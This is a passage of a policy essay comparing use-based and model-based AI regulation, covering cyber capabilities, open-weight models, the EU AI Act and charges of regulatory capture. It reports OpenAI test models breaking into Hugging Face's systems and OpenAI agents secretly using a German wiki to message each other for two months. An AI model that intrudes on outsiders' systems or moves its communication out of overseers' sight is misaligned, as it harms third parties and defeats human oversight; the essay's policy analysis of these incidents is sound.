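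Testers can also give up too soon. In a second project, on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, Claude at first treated an improvement as impossible. A researcher told it that models tend not to try and need prompting, and after several more days it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier ones. A tester who had accepted the first answer would have missed this capability. Examining models has the advantage that a regulator can keep looking without knowing beforehand what it will find, but the search takes time, money and skill.

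Supporters of use-based rules can answer that the same capability also serves defence. The attack exposed HAWK's weakness before anyone relied on it, and Anthropic told the designers in June, a month before publication. A capability test would give the model the same score whether researchers or thieves were running it. This is a strong argument against forbidding the capability, but a weaker one against a review that gives defenders access first, because the order of events in the HAWK case depended on the choices of Anthropic, which held the model.

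### A criminal with a downloaded open-weight model

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A criminal could download one and use it to break into a company's network.

| | Use-based regulation | Model-based regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | The criminal, on paper | The developer, before publishing the weights |
| What could stop the attack | Police, or the target's own security | A refusal to allow publication |
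| Gap | Attackers who cannot be found or do not care | Weights already public, or published abroad |

Use-based regulation assumes a deployer with an address, a compliance officer and something to lose. Criminals do not fit that description and will not file impact assessments. Defenders of use-based regulation reply that hacking and fraud are already crimes whatever the tool, and President Trump ordered prosecutors in June 2026 to prioritize such cases. These laws deter some people, but they are enforced only after the damage is done, and only against attackers whom the police can identify and reach.

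Under model-based regulation, an authority's one good opportunity to act is before a model's weights are published. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the developer of a closed model can monitor users, ban them and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently removes those options, and users can then strip out the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Some models have little of this training to begin with. When the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the model refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks, according to TNW's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

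How much a frontier licence can achieve then depends on how fast open-weight models catch up. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI estimated on 16 October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. AISI had put the lag at four to seven months for the previous generation, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups use different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap has started to widen again.

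An American licence would not bind Z.ai. Even if it worked perfectly on OpenAI and Anthropic, a criminal could download a model with comparable hacking skill about half a year later. That is long enough for software makers to find and repair many flaws with the better model, and AISI treats the gap as preparation time of this kind. The headline in the security newsletter Risky Business, *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, is therefore too strong. But half a year is not long enough to deal with every risk. In late October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each.

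The effect of a licence on cybersecurity also depends on its design. If a review keeps a new closed model from everyone for three months while open-weight developers carry on at their own pace, the defenders' head start shrinks from six or seven months to three or four, and the licence has made things worse. If security teams get the model during the review, they keep their head start. The voluntary scheme in the June order allows for something like this, since it provides for release to trusted partners. Delaying the release also slows open-weight developers if they catch up partly by training on the outputs of released closed models. The case for a licence in cybersecurity therefore depends partly on how open-weight developers catch up.

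A licence is more effective against domestic open-weight releases. An authority could let a developer offer a model through its own servers but refuse permission to publish the weights. That refusal would also rule out the research and private hosting that open weights make possible.

When a model's weights are already public, the use-based side has the more practical remedy of requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to secure their systems. This duty depends on what an organisation does, and it helps whichever model an attacker uses. It is hardly AI regulation, and IBM would probably see that as an advantage.

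### A model that harms outsiders before its release

*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models under internal testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and data. Such a case has no customer and no intended use. Whether model-based regulation catches it depends on what triggers the duties, so the table needs a third column.

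| | Use-based regulation | Model-based, from release | Model-based, from development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Nobody | Nobody yet | The developer |
| What applies | General criminal and civil law | General criminal and civil law | Rules on containment, testing and reporting as well |

A developer testing its own model could be considered its deployer, but the usual lists of high-risk uses do not include model testing. A licence required only for release would not cover testing either. Altman's 2023 proposal would, because it covered development as well as release.

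European law may have the same gap. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk, including the duty to report serious incidents, begin when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it never released.

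In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) considers it an open question whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally, but argues that it often does. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service", which includes supplying a system for one's own use in the Union. Its wording on models mentions only placing them on the market. But one of its recitals treats a model as placed on the market once it forms part of a system, and Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) infers that most models used inside a frontier company would count.

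This reading would cover a model that writes code for the developer's staff every day, but not one still being tested, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. Both that stage and the internal use that follows can last a while. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. The Act does require developers to assess systemic risks during development if the model later goes on sale. That requirement might not apply to a research model that never goes on sale, although such a model can do just as much damage. California's law is more explicit, since it requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models.

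Supporters of use-based regulation can reply that developers can be held liable without a new regime. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm testified that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair practices could already be used to hold AI companies to account. That supports IBM's confidence in the common law. But Ohm also warned that hacking statutes can require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders, and urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, that is, without proof of fault. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Senator Hawley plans a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Compared with IBM's focus on deployers, this is closer to the principle that liability should fall on whoever can fix the fault.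 Montgomery left some room for such a change in 2023, when she conceded that AI might create "discrete situations" in which the law should reconsider who is liable.

Liability cannot compensate for a disaster whose damage exceeds the developer's assets, and it works only if a victim knows what happened. In a separate incident, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, producing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and nobody has shown any measurable harm, so a court would have little to compensate. TNW observes that a duty to report incidents has a related weakness, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, recommended at the September hearing that the law require evaluations during development and internal use, which would be model-based regulation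 starting well before release.

### The EU AI Act as a trial of both approaches

The European Union first drafted rules for uses of AI and later added rules for models. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) dates the Commission's first draft to April 2021, the European Parliament's position with provisions on foundation models to June 2023, and the political agreement to December 2023. The 2021 draft sorted systems by their intended use. ChatGPT, which appeared between the draft and the Parliament's additions, did not fit that scheme because the same product could write a poem or advise a patient.

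The European Round Table for Industry (2023) objected to the additions much as IBM might have, writing to the Commission that stricter duties for these models would mean regulating the technology instead of "the actual risk of the application". *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, was less critical. It welcomed the Parliament's duties as a positive step but thought it unnecessary to apply all of them in full to every provider, large or small. The final Act has two tiers, with documentation duties for general-purpose models generally and duties to test, reduce risks and report incidents for those with systemic risk.

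IBM's public position changed. In 2021 it wanted to keep suppliers of pre-trained models out of the Act's definition of a provider. In March 2024 it applauded the Parliament's approval of the Act, which by then contained the duties on models, and praised the Act's risk-based approach (IBM, 2024). IBM's *What is the Artificial Intelligence Act of the European Union?* names the company's own Granite models among those that the general-purpose rules cover. The European Commission also lists IBM as a signatory of the code of practice for such models. None of this proves that IBM changed its mind, since signing the code was a convenient way to comply with the duties once they were law.

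The duties on models were a late addition, but they took effect before most of the duties for high-risk uses. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most duties for high-risk uses were also due to start in August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date is for listed uses such as hiring, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own safety law, such as medical devices. The biased hiring tool will therefore have no high-risk duties under the Act until more than six years after the first draft, and the hospital assistant may have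 none until August 2028. Older laws on discrimination and medical products apply in the meantime.

Colorado ran into similar trouble with the best-known American law of this type. The 2024 statute required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against discrimination in decisions such as hiring, lending and health care. In August 2025, legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026.

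IBM warned in its 2021 submission that 24 months would be too short to train assessors and prepare technical standards, and the European standards did run late. Use-based rules bind a very large number of companies and need workable tests for hiring, credit, schools, policing and many other fields. The rules for the most capable models are easier to start because they concern a handful of developers, several of which helped to shape the code. Their easier start is weak evidence about which set of rules prevents more harm, and Europe will have no evidence on the rules for high-risk uses before 2028.

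## The charges of regulatory capture against both sides

Several of the companies bound by Europe's rules for general-purpose models also helped shape the code of practice for complying with them. Critics are suspicious of such arrangements, and in the American debate they have accused both camps of asking for rules that suit their own business.

### What capture means

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He reasoned that an influential industry would seek rules that keep newcomers out rather than a cash subsidy, because newcomers would claim a share of the subsidy. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. Stigler added that industries also want help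 with related products, so butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread.

Both ideas apply to AI. A licence controls who can enter the market. IBM's scheme does not control entry, but it could raise demand for other things IBM sells, much as a policy that promotes bread helps to sell butter.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". An anniversary essay in ProMarket counts overclaiming among the article's core weaknesses. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), define capture more broadly than the model based on Stigler's article, so that it also covers companies that lobby for weaker rules. Under their definition, capture occurs only when industry influence produces a policy outcome that goes against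 the public interest. Successful lobbying for a rule that serves the public interest is therefore not capture, and neither is lobbying that fails.

The charges in the AI debate tend to confuse a company's motives with the effects of its proposal. According to the blog Conversable Economist (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman's work shows how the two can differ. American rules that make companies prove new drugs safe and effective may benefit patients on balance, but large firms can bear the cost far more easily than small ones. A proposal can therefore shut out rivals even if the company is sincere, or protect the public even if the company is acting in its own interest.

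### The charge against licensing

If a licence cost a developer $20 million a year in tests, audits and lawyers, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2% of it on the licence, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. Established firms can also more easily wait for a decision and employ people who know the officials. Open-weight developers would also be unable to meet a licence condition that required them to monitor users or withdraw a faulty model.

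In late 2023, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, told a Senate forum that large companies had an interest in "hyping up fear" to bring about licensing rules that would "pull up the ladder" for new entrants (*Written Statement of Andrew Ng*). He had already called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea" in a newspaper interview, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. According to Futurism, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He warned that if they succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI" (Tech Newsday, *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good*, 2023).

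IBM made a milder charge in a policy statement that IT-Online reprinted, warning that licensing would "inadvertently" raise costs and "cement the market power of a few players". This claim is easier to defend than LeCun's because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

The accusers had interests of their own. Meta published the weights of its leading models and might have needed permission to continue. In December 2023 it joined IBM and others in founding the AI Alliance, which Fortune (2023) described as an apparent attempt to challenge the perceived dominance of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies' accusations of capture that seem to serve their own interests. These interests are a reason to check the accusations, but they do not refute them. The charge also had some support, because Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, welcomed licensing.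 Its president, Brad Smith (2023), in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, called the Blumenthal–Hawley framework "a strong and positive step".

Altman replied at the hearing that the licence should bind only the leading companies. That would exempt the start-up in the example as long as its model stayed below the threshold. But the start-up would bear the full cost of the licence once it built a model good enough to compete with OpenAI's, so the exemption protects small developers better than it protects competition at the frontier.

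Wei and colleagues interviewed an economist who thought that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", presumably because the cost of training already keeps most firms out. The argument is persuasive for companies that want to lead, but less so for open-weight developers, who can follow a few months behind at lower cost. Ball adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for new barriers against competitors in recent decades, and that large ones have more often used existing regulations to their advantage.

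### OpenAI's changes of position

If OpenAI wanted a licence as a barrier to rivals, it should have kept asking for one. Its record is less consistent than that.

In 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a white paper on the draft AI Act. The white paper became public in June 2023, a month after Altman's testimony. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites it as an example of regulatory capture because it urged a narrow reading of the high-risk rules for general-purpose systems. OpenAI argued that a model such as GPT-3 is not high-risk in itself, though people can put it to high-risk uses. IBM makes much the same argument. The white paper does not strictly contradict the licence that Altman proposed in Washington, since he exempted the models of the day, but both positions spared the products OpenAI was then selling.

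At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, Senator Cruz asked Altman how much harm a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would do to America's position in AI. Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". The question was loaded, and the EU's AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to get approval before release. But Altman had asked for licensing two years earlier, and licensing is a form of prior approval.

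By September 2026, two months after its own models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI was asking for binding rules again. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety requirements, including common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. Altman wrote that AI progress should be slower than it could be and that the sacrifice would be worth it.

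This record looks more like a company adjusting its requests to the political mood than a steady campaign for a barrier to entry, although Altman may also have changed his mind about the risks. Self-interest could still explain the latest call. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that competitors have to bear the same costs. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says each company should ensure the safety of its own models. A law requiring independent assessment would probably change more at Meta than at OpenAI, and it might also make Meta's models safer.

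### The charge against IBM

IBM sells AI to other businesses and does not compete to build the most capable models. In 2025 TIME described IBM as betting on lean, cheap models for specific uses, in contrast to OpenAI and other developers of very large models. IBM publishes the weights of its Granite models. About a week before Montgomery testified, it previewed watsonx, a platform on which companies build and run their own AI. The platform included a "toolkit for governance", according to Axios' *IBM's generative AI strike force* (2023).

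Precision regulation suits IBM's business. It requires little of model developers beyond disclosure, while banks, hospitals and employers must assess, test and monitor their systems, and IBM sells software for that work. In written answers, Montgomery also asked Congress to override state laws and to give individuals no right to sue under the new rules. Both measures would reduce legal costs for IBM and its customers.

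Lindsey Sample, an IBM employee, listed transparency, explainability, bias mitigation and risk management as themes of the testimony in a post on the company's community site, and wrote that all of these "can be managed and addressed with watsonx.governance". One employee's post is weak evidence that IBM designed the policy to sell the software, especially as the policy is three years older than watsonx. It is better evidence that a law along IBM's lines would probably bring IBM customers.

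Krishna replies that IBM accepts liability. In Politico's *IBM CEO*, an interview from autumn 2023, he wanted developers to be liable for flaws in their systems and deployers for misuse. He said this position "doesn't probably make me very popular amongst everybody". He acknowledged that IBM would also face legal risk, but said the risk was limited because IBM mainly builds models for other companies, which have a financial interest in obeying the law. Models such as ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2 are open to a much wider range of users.

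So the concession is real, but it would cost IBM less than it would cost its rivals. IBM had also just promised to cover business customers accused of unintentionally infringing copyright with its generative AI, and Krishna expected this to "accelerate the market". Accepting liability can help a company like IBM sell to cautious banks.

However, opposing licensing does not serve IBM's interests in every respect. In May 2026 Fox Business mentioned a 13% fall in IBM's shares after headlines about competitors such as Anthropic. A licensing system that delayed new frontier models would have slowed those competitors. The amendment IBM proposed in Brussels in 2021 is harder to defend, because it would have exempted suppliers of pre-trained models, and IBM is one of them.

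### Interviews, public comments and lobbying

Wei and colleagues looked for capture more systematically. In January and February 2024 they conducted 17 interviews, including one group interview. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States, the EU and Britain. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Each interviewee described the goals of AI regulation, the companies trying to influence it and their methods.

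Most interviewees feared that industry would bring about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, which is the danger that Ng and LeCun described. One expert's example of weak regulation was a law that moves duties from the developers of general-purpose models to deployers. Three interviewees said that companies had pushed for rules on individual uses instead of rules that directly regulate general-purpose systems. These remarks describe a position close to IBM's, though they also fit OpenAI's white paper.

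Interviewees most often mentioned agenda-setting, meaning control over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, as a channel of influence. It came up in 15 interviews, compared with 13 for direct advocacy and 10 for influence through academia. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American policy. The study records the impressions of a small sample, chosen partly for convenience, and it predates the 2025 fights over state laws. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, and see the industry's influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

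For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, they should have cited the most sources. Businesses instead cited fewer sources than other commenters in comments of equal length, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone offer little support for this form of capture. But companies also meet privately with officials, and those meetings leave no such record.

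Lobbying disclosures cover some of that activity. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. IBM used 41 of them, the thirteenth-highest number. Microsoft used 63 and Meta 55, while OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the 31 largest clients.

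The frontier developers have since spent more. The 2026 figures below come from Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns for political reform. The older IBM figure comes from a filing quoted by Quiver Quantitative (2025), an investor data service.

| Company | Quarter | Federal lobbying, all subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Q2 2026 | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet | Q2 2026 | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | Q2 2026 | about $3 million |
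| Anthropic | Q2 2026 | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | Q2 2026 | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | Q2 2026 | $1.2 million |
| IBM | Q2 2025 | $1.22 million |

Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown especially fast, from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.56 million a year later, according to Fortune (2026). IBM says on its disclosure page that it makes no political donations and has no political action committee.

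The lobbying spending doesn't divide neatly between supporters of regulating uses and supporters of regulating models. The totals include work on taxes, procurement and quantum computing, and companies list the subjects they lobbied on in their filings but not their positions. The largest spenders also disagree. Microsoft welcomed licensing in 2023, while Meta's chief scientist attacked it. IBM had more AI lobbyists in 2025 than either OpenAI or Anthropic, so it is hard to describe it as a small outsider resisting the frontier developers' lobbying.

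### Judging the proposals by their effects

Since motives are so hard to establish, it is more useful to ask what each proposal would do if it became law.

Altman's licence would put most of the cost on a handful of developers, including his own company, while IBM's scheme would spread it over thousands of deployers, many of them small. The objection about fixed costs therefore also applies to IBM's plan. A credit union with one loan-scoring model may need much the same impact assessment as a national bank. Peltzman cites the American banking reforms of 2010 as safety rules whose costs drove many smaller banks out of business. Ng suggests making duties heavier as an application reaches more people, which would help the credit union but leave its applicants with less protection.

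Altman would exempt small developers, and the main risk is that new competitors would cross the threshold just as they become serious rivals. IBM would exempt low-risk uses, which is reasonable, but it would also leave developers of general-purpose models, including IBM, with few duties.

Neither side has fully kept industry out of writing the standards. IBM's 2020 paper relied on standards that companies help to write. Altman's 2023 proposal was better on this point because it gave the job to a public agency, with independent audits. More recent proposals from frontier developers give industry a larger role. Huamani reports that Hassabis wants a standards body that would probably need industry funding, and that Elon Musk, who founded xAI, suggested giving competitors a week or two to review each new model. Competitors would have the expertise to find faults but also a reason to delay a rival's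 release.

A company's general support for regulation means less than its response to a binding bill. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to have safety plans but not licences, and argued that such rules should be federal. IBM sought exemptions from the EU's AI Act while it was a draft and praised it after Parliament approved it. In October 2025, when asked about federal AI rules, Krishna pointed to existing laws.
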